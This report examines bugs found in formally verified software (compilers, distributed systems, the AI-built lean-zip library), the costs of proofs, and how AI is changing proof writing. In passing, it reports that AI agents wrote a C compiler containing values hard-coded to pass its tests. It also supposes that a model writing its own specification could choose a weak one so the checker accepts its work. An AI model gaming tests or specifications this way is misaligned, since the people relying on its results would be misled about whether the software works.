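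For code already in safe Rust, a proof of memory safety would add little, which weakens one of the main arguments for verifying ordinary software. Proofs would still be useful for unsafe blocks, where a small amount of code can undermine the guarantee for the whole program. They could also show that a translated program behaves like the original, with the old code supplying most of the specification. For permission checks and other logic, someone would first have to specify the intended behaviour, which is also the first step in a full proof of behaviour.

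## Defects found in formally verified software

A proof, like Rust's rules, should exclude bugs that nobody has found yet. One way to test this is to search verified programs for bugs as thoroughly as ordinary ones and see where the bugs are. Researchers tested a C compiler this way in 2011 and three distributed systems in 2017. In 2026 an AI agent tested a compression library that other AI agents had written and proved correct.

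### Random tests of C compilers

Most proofs about source code include the compiler in their trusted computing base (TCB), because a compiler bug can make even a correct program misbehave. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs.

Each random program makes some calculations and prints a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled it with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, it probably had a bug. It was difficult to write programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effect is undefined, such as following a null pointer, and 52 where the compiler may choose between several behaviours. Csmith had to keep all of these from affecting the result, because otherwise two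 correct compilers could disagree.

In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of the 79 serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC evaluated 1 > 255 as true when the two numbers had certain types.

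CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time to test it with their tool Csmith and found no wrong translations in the verified steps. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the same kind of step. In the commercial compilers, they found both crashes and wrong translations within a few hours.

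They did find bugs in the rest of CompCert. Six were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified steps. One of them affected this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1. The function returned 0 when compiled with CompCert. The front end had introduced the error, and the verified steps then correctly translated the faulty program.

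Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which is part of the proof's specification. For a function that needed a lot of memory, CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for this number, so the minimum is −32,768, but the description omitted that limit. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction. There were also a handful of crashes. Keles's blog post about proofs and testing mentions only two CompCert bugs, which is too few.

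CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations. However, Csmith didn't generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so it could not have found errors in how CompCert handles them.

Testing also improved the ordinary compilers. Across the versions that Yang and colleagues compared, the crash rates of GCC and LLVM on random programs fell at least a thousandfold, partly because developers fixed the reported bugs. But *EMI Testing*, by Su, Afshari and colleagues, reports that a later method found more than 1,000 bugs in the same two compilers in three years. A discussion on Regehr's blog suggests that newer tools do so well partly because developers had had years to fix the bugs Csmith could find, but not the ones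 the newer tools find. The guarantee from a valid proof doesn't depend on which tool is used to look for bugs.

### Sixteen bugs in distributed systems

A distributed system can keep copies of the same data on several servers, so it still works if one fails. The protocol that keeps the copies consistent is hard to implement because messages can arrive late, twice or never. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months searching for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16, none of them in the protocols. In the table, "shim" means the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system.

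| System | Location | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Specification | Did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Chapar | Specification | A check in an example client was always true |
| IronFleet | Tools | The build tool reported success after the prover crashed |
| IronFleet | Tools | The verifier reported success after the user interrupted it |
| IronFleet | Tools | The prover came with incompatible libraries and crashed |
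| Verdi | Shim | Assumed that a request always arrives in one piece |
| Verdi | Shim | Spaces and line breaks in a client's data could add extra commands |
| Verdi | Shim | Could not restart if the last log entry was incomplete |
| Verdi | Shim | Erased the old copy of its state before safely writing the new one |
| Verdi | Shim | Ignored saved data if the file failed to open once |
| Verdi | Shim | Crashed because a buffer was too small for large messages |
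| Verdi | Shim | Stopped answering clients after trying to send too large a message |
| Verdi | Shim | Ran out of stack memory when one server was far behind |
| Chapar | Shim | Applied an update again if the network duplicated it |
| Chapar | Shim | Did not resend lost updates |
| Chapar | Shim | Parts of a failed message could end up in later ones |

Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs at all.

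The stack overflow in Verdi is a borderline case, because it happened in a function generated from verified code. The function calls itself once for every log entry that another server has missed, and it crashed the server when there were more than 500,000 such entries. The proof showed that the function returns the right list but did not cover how much memory it needs.

IronFleet's specification bug concerns repeated requests. If a client gets no answer, it may send the same request again, and the servers should recognise the repeat. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they did not think the property they had set out to prove included this guarantee. Someone who built a payment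 service on IronFleet might have assumed that the proof covered repeated requests.

The most worrying bug was in IronFleet's build tool. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the error count, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, the tool accepted any program, even one containing a plainly false statement. This could happen in practice because IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

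For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues read a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. One of these protocols, Raft, has a formal specification. Antithesis, which sells software testing, points out that programmers can still make mistakes when they turn such a specification into code. Verdi's proof covers the code as well as the design.

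Fonseca and colleagues also explain why bugs should be rare in the verified parts. A bug can survive there only if the developers make a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, that happens to hide the first.

### seL4 and cryptographic code

Nobody appears to have made a comparable independent search of the verified microkernel seL4, so its record since the proof is harder to judge. If few people have searched the verified code, a lack of reported bugs is weaker evidence of correctness than the six years of processor time spent testing CompCert. A search would probably find more bugs in the assembly and start-up code, which the proof assumes to be correct, than in the verified code. The GCC bugs that Yang and colleagues found are also a reason to verify the compiler's output, as seL4's developers do on some processors.

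Cryptography is well suited to proof because published standards define exactly what most functions should calculate. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Microsoft is using Lean, a programming language and proof checker, to verify its cryptographic library SymCrypt. De Moura is Lean's chief architect.

As with seL4, the specification may leave out timing. In de Moura's example, an AI rewrites an encryption library, and one branch in the new code depends on bits of the secret key. The code returns correct results, but its running time can reveal something about the key.

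The specification also has to cover bad input. Suppose it requires only that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original:

decrypt(encrypt(message)) = message

The wolfSSL function that decrypted messages without checking for tampering could satisfy this requirement. Ruling out the defect would take a second requirement, that decryption reject altered messages.

### How AI agents built lean-zip

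The main theorem about lean-zip has the same form as this decryption rule. The library is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, written and proved in Lean. De Moura describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation behind Lean, had Claude build it with minimal guidance:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format and of DEFLATE, the compression method it uses.
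2. The new version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated the main properties as theorems and proved them.
4. It began writing a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the first. This was still unfinished in February 2026.

De Moura mentions one agent, whereas kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, says there were ten. The main theorem says that for all data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte) and every compression level,

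decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The one-gigabyte size limit comes from the proof, not from the zlib format. Claude had given the proof an upper limit on the number of steps, and one gigabyte was small enough for the proof to work.

The theorem is a strong guarantee against losing data, but two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so it does not by itself show that lean-zip produces valid zlib files. De Moura's evidence for that is the test suite. The theorem also does not cover how `decompress` handles files that lean-zip's own compressor did not make, which are the files attackers would normally send.

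### Fuzzing lean-zip

kirancodes had another Claude agent search lean-zip for flaws. He first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up early because it knew the code was verified. He also removed the parts that call the original C version of zlib. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs. It also used several sanitizers and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on known kinds of zlib vulnerability.

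A search for bugs in lean-zip found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it did find a heap overflow in Lean's runtime, the C and C++ code every Lean program relies on while it runs. It also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader.

A 156-byte ZIP file triggers both bugs. Its header has a field for the size of the compressed data, and the archive reader calls the runtime to read that many bytes without checking the value against the size of the file. This is essentially the same mistake as in `read_name`.

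For the overflow, the header gives the largest possible 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes of memory, because it needs 24 for its own records. Here that would be

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23

The amount of memory to reserve is too large for a 64-bit number, so it wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserves a tiny piece of memory and then tries to read an enormous amount of data into it. The theorem is still true, because it describes what the functions do with data already in memory. But it assumes that the runtime stores that data correctly, and a program that reads data through a faulty runtime can be attacked before the verified functions start.

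This bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, so other Lean programs that let an attacker choose the size of a read were also at risk. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April. The runtime now checks the addition and reports that it has run out of memory.

The crash happens when the header claims a size of several exabytes, which is too small to wrap around but far more than any computer's memory. The program tries to reserve that much memory and stops. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first and rejects the file. The crash doesn't contradict any proof, because no theorem covered lean-zip's archive reader. kirancodes is wrong to describe the code he tested as "purely the verified code", and he later acknowledges that the archive reader was never verified. The fix to Lean's runtime doesn't remove this second bug, because the archive reader still has to check the size.

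The main theorem may not explain the clean result for the rest of the code, because most of the fuzzers' files were probably malformed and the theorem doesn't cover those. Lean's own rules are a more likely explanation. Like Rust, Lean doesn't let ordinary code read outside an array. Programmers can either have the program check each position as it runs or prove in advance that the position is valid. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) shows such a proof in a decoder for Zstandard, another compression format. The decoder reads the first byte of a block, and a two-line proof shows that the block is never empty.

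The search was also fairly short. Sixteen fuzzers ran for 19 hours, about 300 hours of fuzzing in total, whereas Google's model-written harnesses found new flaws in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. Without the same search on an ordinary C version of zlib, it is hard to say how many flaws this search should have found.

Users of lean-zip also have to make sure they are running the verified functions. The project's README, kim-em's *lean-zip*, describes it as a way to use the C libraries for zlib and Zstandard from Lean, and its examples call functions with different names from those in the theorem. The README also warns of a flaw in how lean-zip unpacks archives, which a theorem about compression can't rule out. The library creates a folder and then writes files into it, and between those steps another user of the same computer could replace the folder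 with a link to somewhere else.

### Why bugs per thousand lines mislead

The verified system Verdi and the ordinary system LogCabin both implement Raft. Fonseca and colleagues found eight bugs in Verdi's 54,000 lines of code and counted 23 in LogCabin's 27,000. That is 0.15 bugs per thousand lines for Verdi and 0.85 for LogCabin, so on this measure alone the verified system looks almost six times better.

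But Verdi's 54,000 lines include its proofs. ImperialViolet mentions that seL4 has more than 20 times as many lines of proof as of C. If Verdi's proofs are 20 times as long as its program, the program would have only about 2,600 lines and 3.1 bugs per thousand lines, more than three times LogCabin's rate.

The bug counts aren't comparable either. The researchers searched Verdi for bugs themselves, but for LogCabin they counted the bugs other people had reported over a year, leaving out minor ones. They decline to compare the totals because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Research prototypes have few users or attackers to find their bugs.

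Developers also tend to verify programs that suit the method. De Moura acknowledges that zlib is simpler than a database because it does one thing at a time and has a clear written standard. None of the three verified distributed systems was multithreaded. ImperialViolet's language models had to change the decoder's code to make it easier to prove correct, which made it ten times slower than the standard program. Fast code is often more complicated, so it may have more bugs and be harder to verify.

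Comparing the verified and unverified parts of the same program is fairer. In CompCert, the same people wrote both parts, and users run them equally often. Csmith sent the same random programs through both, and only the unverified front end mistranslated any. Even this comparison may favour proofs, because developers may have left unverified the parts that were hardest to specify. Still, this result and the absence of protocol bugs in the distributed systems are good evidence that proofs prevent nearly all the bugs their specifications cover. They don't show whether spending the same money on testing would have prevented as many, since none of these studies compared the two at equal cost.

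### Finding bugs in specifications and trusted code

All the bugs in these verified programs were in unverified code, the specification, the tools or the proof's assumptions. Fuzzers and AI agents can search these parts too. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that simulate lost messages, duplicated messages and incomplete disk writes. Together with checks on the specification and the verifier, these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

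To test a specification, the researchers used a tool that disabled program statements at random and ran the verifier again. If the altered program still passed, the specification probably didn't require what those statements did. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to remove the protection against repeated requests in a way that still passed the verifier. People had to choose the functions, but a language model might make better guesses than a random tool.

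Specifications can also be wrong about existing software. The investment firm Paradigm sponsors a project to describe Solidity, a programming language for blockchains, in Lean. In *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, Paradigm expects that this description still differs from the real compiler in many places, so it runs a contest that awards people points for submitting programs that expose a difference. An automatic test checks each submission, and an AI agent then corrects the description or asks a person to decide.

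Keles recommends keeping verified code as a reference when it is too slow for daily use. Developers then write a faster version and check whether the two agree on many random inputs. The proof doesn't cover the faster version, so its safety still depends on testing, but the verified code gives the tests a reliable source of correct answers.

The proof checker also needs testing. Lean's core, which checks each step of a proof, has only a few thousand lines of code, and de Moura says independent versions in other languages serve as a cross-check. But Lean also has a shortcut called `native_decide`, which proves a statement by compiling and running a program, so the compiler has to be correct too. The Zulip Chat Archive (2025) describes a bug that let this shortcut prove a false statement. In logic, anything follows from a false statement, so someone could have used the bug to "prove" any program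 correct. A developer posted a fix within half an hour of the report.

In the distributed systems, the specification, shim and auxiliary tools that contained the bugs usually had only a few hundred lines of code. An AI agent could search this code many times for much less than the cost of scanning Firefox, but an attacker could do the same.

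## What proofs cost now, and when it pays to wait

Searching the small unproved parts of a verified program for bugs takes little effort, but writing the proof has taken years of expert work. If AI quickly reduces the work a proof requires, a project may do better to harden its software now and write the proof later.

### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The most detailed record is for the microkernel seL4. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) breaks down the work.

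| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the detailed design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code meets the detailed design | 3 |

The correctness proof took 20.5 person-years, more than nine times the effort of writing the kernel. Together, the kernel and proof cost $362 per line of C. Klein and colleagues estimate that a second kernel of this kind would cost $127 per line because the tools now exist. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) puts the original effort at 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of C. The proof ratio is slightly too low and should be about 27 to 1, because Trustworthy Systems had verified only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines at the time.

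AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* reports that the C compiler CompCert took six person-years and 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. An earlier version had 42,000 lines, of which about 14 percent were the compiler itself and 76 percent its correctness proof, or roughly five lines of proof per line of program. The ratio is lower than seL4's partly because CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, so they didn't have to connect separate C code to the logic.

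A proof also has to be updated when the code changes. Klein and colleagues added a simple system call to seL4 in one day and needed up to a week to update the proof. Adding single-use permissions for answering messages affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to verify. This change broke several invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation has to preserve. However, the verified code needed no more bug fixes.

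Invariants may also explain why large programs are so expensive to verify. Each new operation has to preserve all the old invariants, and each new invariant has to hold for all the old operations. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites limited data, some of it from seL4, suggesting that effort grows with the square of a program's size. If a program of *L* lines took *P* person-years, one of *n* lines would take

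P × (n/L)²

The essay uses 10,000 lines and 20 person-years for seL4. Its formula gives these estimates, in person-years, for four of the programs it suggests verifying.

| Program | Lines of code | Without AI | With AI, 10 times faster | With AI, 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, which runs virtual machines | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| libcurl | 149,000 | 4,400 | 440 | 44 |
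| SQLite | 156,000 | 4,900 | 490 | 49 |

Because the formula squares the number of lines, dividing a program into independent components greatly reduces the estimated work. A single program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years to verify, but ten independent components of 10,000 lines each would take 200 in total. De Moura expects verified components to be combined like this, each with its own proof. That requires narrow, well-defined interfaces, which many old C programs don't have.

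According to the essay, a speed-up of 3 to 10 times is plausible over the next few years. This estimate may be too cautious, because it relies partly on studies in which AI made programmers at most about 50 percent faster. The port of Bun, at half a million lines in 11 days, was far faster than that, although translating code is a different task from proving it correct.

### What AI-written proofs cost

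Proof writing suits language models because a checker rejects every invalid proof. A model can therefore make as many attempts as the budget allows. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) points out that the checker also keeps the model out of the trusted computing base.

That paper describes LemmaNet, a system that proves verification conditions for existing C programs, including parsers and parts of operating systems. The two conditions on `len` in `read_name` are simple examples of these conditions. LemmaNet first prepares lemmas, intermediate results that make the main proof easier. Preparing them costs an average of 12 to 17 cents per condition, depending on the benchmark, excluding the cost of using the model during the proof itself. Proving a condition takes 165 seconds on average.

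Model fees can be high on a large project. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) calls the price of existing proof agents "prohibitively high" and counts about 70,000 proof goals in the verification of seL4. At an assumed $20 a goal, the fees would come to $1.4 million if the agent proved every goal. By Klein and colleagues' figures, the 11 person-years spent on the seL4-specific proofs cost about $1.5 million. At $20 a goal, AI would therefore save years of human work but little money. If the price were $2 a goal, it would save most of the money too.

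One way to make proofs cheaper is to vary the method with the goal. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) criticises earlier systems for applying similar procedures to easy and hard goals and for making many attempts. Its system, CoCo-Prover, uses a router to choose among four specialised agents. The paper also recommends comparing systems by how much they prove for the same money, which would make the price of proofs easier to track than it is from success rates alone.

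### How much AI can prove

Results depend heavily on the language and the task. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore missing hints so that the verifier accepts a program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best result rose from about 68 percent in the original study to 89 percent for a single newer model, and that the newer models together solved 96 percent. According to the thesis, these tasks are local repairs and don't test whether a model can correct a specification or verify a whole repository.

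Writing both the program and the proof is harder, especially in Rust. In one comparison from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the best model succeeded on 76.4 percent of tasks in Dafny but only 30.7 percent in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust. All nine models combined solved fewer than half of the Verus tasks. These results are more than a year old, so current models would probably do better.

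*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* reports that an agent called Aleph prover solved 94 percent of VeriSoftBench, a set of proof goals from real projects such as verified compilers. If an agent did as well on seL4, people would still have to prove about 4,200 of 70,000 goals, probably among the hardest. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example of a hard seL4 goal. Language models failed to prove that swapping two capabilities (access permissions) leaves all kernel objects valid, even after several rounds of error messages from the proof checker.

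General coding agents have produced substantial proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one step of a compiler correct. They gave it high-level guidance and reviewed the proofs, but rarely had to explain the reasoning. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that such agents do better in Coq than systems built specifically for proofs. It also notes that earlier Coq benchmarks left out concurrency and shared memory, which make real software difficult to verify.

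*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes a new 47-instruction interpreter that a language model wrote around a core proved in Rocq. The C++ version generated from that core passed all 265 of the model's tests, and 98.2 million fuzzing inputs caused no crash or hang. The fuzzing is better evidence, because the model wrote both the core and the tests and may have misunderstood an instruction the same way in each. Lean-zip seems to be the only published AI-written rewrite of an existing library that has a proof.

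Ordinary code is still far cheaper. De Moura mentions a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel AI agents wrote for Anthropic in two weeks for under $20,000, or less than 20 cents a line. He says the compiler contains values hard-coded to satisfy its tests, and that AI can't yet prove it correct.

### The cost of specifications

A checker can't detect whether a specification matches what people wanted. If one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can make its task easier by choosing a weak specification, and the checker will accept the result. So someone who understands the program's purpose has to read the specification.

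Specifications took half a person-year of the 20.5 recorded for seL4, but they limit how much effort AI can save. If AI cut the other 20 person-years by a factor of 100 and left specification work unchanged, the total would fall 29-fold to 0.7 person-years, and specifications would make up most of what remained.

Half a person-year is also too little for most existing software. The seL4 team designed the kernel and its specification together, so they knew what each operation was meant to do. Even so, the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the main specification and 200 in the detailed design. About half of these concerned bugs in the algorithms or design. For curl or an old COBOL program, someone would first have to work out the intended behaviour, perhaps long after the original programmers had left. Experts get specifications wrong too. *How Could Formal Verification Help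 with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 study that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services.

De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. A person and an AI write this simple version together, and the AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. Developers could run the specification on thousands of real files and compare its output with the old program's, which would expose many misunderstandings before anyone pays for a proof. The comparison would not reveal mistakes that the specification and the old program share.

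### Whether proofs will become common

Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because much of the damage falls on users rather than developers. He expects AI to automate proof writing within a few years and make it vastly cheaper. Developers would then have to learn to write good specifications, which he thinks is much easier than writing proofs by hand. He also expects AI to increase demand for proofs, because people would rather have a proof than review large amounts of AI-written code.

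De Moura goes further and argues that verification will save time, because companies in fields such as aviation now spend years on testing and certification. As evidence of progress, he describes a mathematician who worked with an AI agent to formalise the Prime Number Theorem in three weeks, when an earlier formalisation took dozens of people more than a year. However, mathematicians had long agreed on the theorem's statement. Most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, so progress in mathematics is better evidence about proof writing than about verification as a whole.

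Testing should often still come first. A failed proof attempt may mean that the claim is false or only that nobody has found the proof yet, whereas one failing test shows that the claim is false. A few minutes of random testing can therefore avoid the expense of having a model attempt an impossible proof. Some properties also lack a usable mathematical model. To find out how fast a program runs on a particular processor, it is easier to run it there than to describe the processor's caches and branch prediction in logic. Neither point is a reason to avoid proving memory safety or access control, which have good mathematical models.

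*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes other obstacles that would remain even if proofs were cheap. Some programming languages have no precise mathematical definition. COBOL has so many vendor dialects that a 1990s attempt to define it covered only about 40 percent of the language. The multi-core version of seL4 remains unverified because researchers lack adequate methods for reasoning about concurrent systems.

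Users may not adopt verified software even when it exists. The generated code in HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, didn't match Firefox's style conventions, which complicated Mozilla's adoption of it. In March 2026, the verified compiler CompCert was qualified for an avionics computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time a developer of critical flight software could claim credit towards certification for using CompCert, whose website calls the qualification "a huge effort". Fifteen years earlier, the testing tool Csmith had found no wrong translations in the compiler's verified steps.

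### When waiting pays

The following example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. A proof for some component costs $5 million today and half as much each year. Until the proof is in place, flaws in the component cause losses of *A* million dollars a year. The proof would prevent all of them. After waiting *t* years, the owner has paid, in millions of dollars,

A × t + 5/2ᵗ

Without hardening, the component loses $4 million a year. With hardening, it loses $1 million.

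| Years waited | Price of the proof | Total without hardening | Total with hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00m | $5.00m | $5.00m |
| 1 | $2.50m | $6.50m | $3.50m |
| 2 | $1.25m | $9.25m | $3.25m |
| 3 | $0.63m | $12.63m | $3.63m |

If the owner doesn't harden the component, proving it now is cheapest. If the owner does harden it, the cheapest option is to wait two years and buy the proof for $1.25 million. Waiting another year saves money whenever the price of the proof will fall by more than the component will lose in that year. The price falls by $2.5 million in the first year, $1.25 million in the second and $0.63 million in the third, and the third drop is smaller than the hardened component's losses for that year.

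The result changes with the inputs:

| Case | Yearly loss | Yearly fall in price | Best time to buy | Price then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | $4m | 50% | now | $5m |
| Hardening | $1m | 50% | after 2 years | $1.25m |
| Hardening removes almost all losses | $10,000 | 50% | after 8 years | $20,000 |
| Hardening, but proofs stay expensive | $1m | 10% | now | $5m |
| Hardening, but a disaster remains possible | $5m | 50% | now | $5m |

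With losses of $10,000 a year, there is almost no financial case for a proof. If the component stays in use for ten years, buying the proof at the best moment saves about $500 compared with never buying it, and keeping the proof up to date would cost more than that.

If the price falls by only 10 percent a year, waiting a year saves $0.5 million but loses $1 million. In that case, hardening the component doesn't delay the proof, provided that the component will be in use for more than five years. Waiting is worthwhile for the owner of a hardened component only if the price falls by more than 20 percent in the first year.

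The last case adds a 2 percent yearly chance of a failure that costs $200 million, a risk that hardening doesn't reduce. This adds $4 million to the expected yearly loss, so the owner should prove the component now. If the chance is 0.5 percent, the expected yearly loss is $2 million and waiting one year costs less. An owner who would be bankrupted by such a failure might still refuse to wait, even though waiting costs less on average. These conclusions assume that the specification covers the failure.

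The example leaves out the cost of hardening. If hardening costs $0.5 million a year, the best wait drops from two years to one, and above $1.5 million a year, proving the component immediately is cheaper. The few thousand dollars per correct patch in DARPA's competition did not include paying people to review, release and install patches, so the full cost may be considerable for a busy project.

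A proof also takes time to write. The main seL4 proof took more than four years, from April 2005 to July 2009. If the proof in the example took two years, the owner would lose $8 million in the meantime with an unhardened component and $2 million with a hardened one. Hardening is therefore worthwhile even if the owner orders the proof today.

The least certain factor in deciding whether to wait is how fast the price of proofs will fall. Rising benchmark scores show that models can prove more, but nobody seems to have tracked the price of the same proof from year to year. The price may also fall unevenly. If proof writing becomes almost free while specifications still need experts, the total cost of verification will drop quickly at first and then level off, leaving less reason to keep waiting.

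### Whether hardening takes money from proofs

In the example, the price falls whatever the owner does, but somebody has to pay for the tools that make proofs cheaper. Such tools accounted for 9 of the 20.5 person-years that went into seL4. If every company hardens its software and waits for others to build the tools, the price may fall by 10 percent a year instead of 50, and they will all have been wrong to wait. Widely used open-source software already has this problem, since everyone benefits from a verified library but no single user has much reason to pay for it.

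Hardening could make this worse by reducing the losses that would persuade companies to invest in verification. It also produces results that are easy to show to a funder, such as hundreds of bugs fixed in a month, while a proof project may have little to show for years. Galois makes a similar objection when it warns against an endless race to patch, but it doesn't claim that patching has taken money from verification. There seem to be no public figures on whether it has.

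The best reply is that much of the spending serves both bug-finding and proof. Claude Code and similar agents find bugs, write patches and construct proofs, so investment in better general models helps all three. Bug reports also help with specifications. The two-byte file for `read_name` shows that the length must not exceed the data in the file, which is one of the conditions a proof needs. When kirancodes had an agent fuzz lean-zip, the crash it found drew attention to an archive reader that had no specification. Old bug reports can also test a new specification, which should rule out all of those bugs.

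But a specification drawn only from bug reports covers the mistakes people have already found. Writing one also takes time from the people who understand the software, and projects such as curl and OpenSSL have little to spare while bug reports keep arriving. Proofs also need work that bug-finding budgets don't fund, including mathematical definitions of programming languages, libraries of proved results and better benchmarks. Galois wants to begin with the benchmarks, which would also provide the missing evidence about how fast the cost of a proof is falling.
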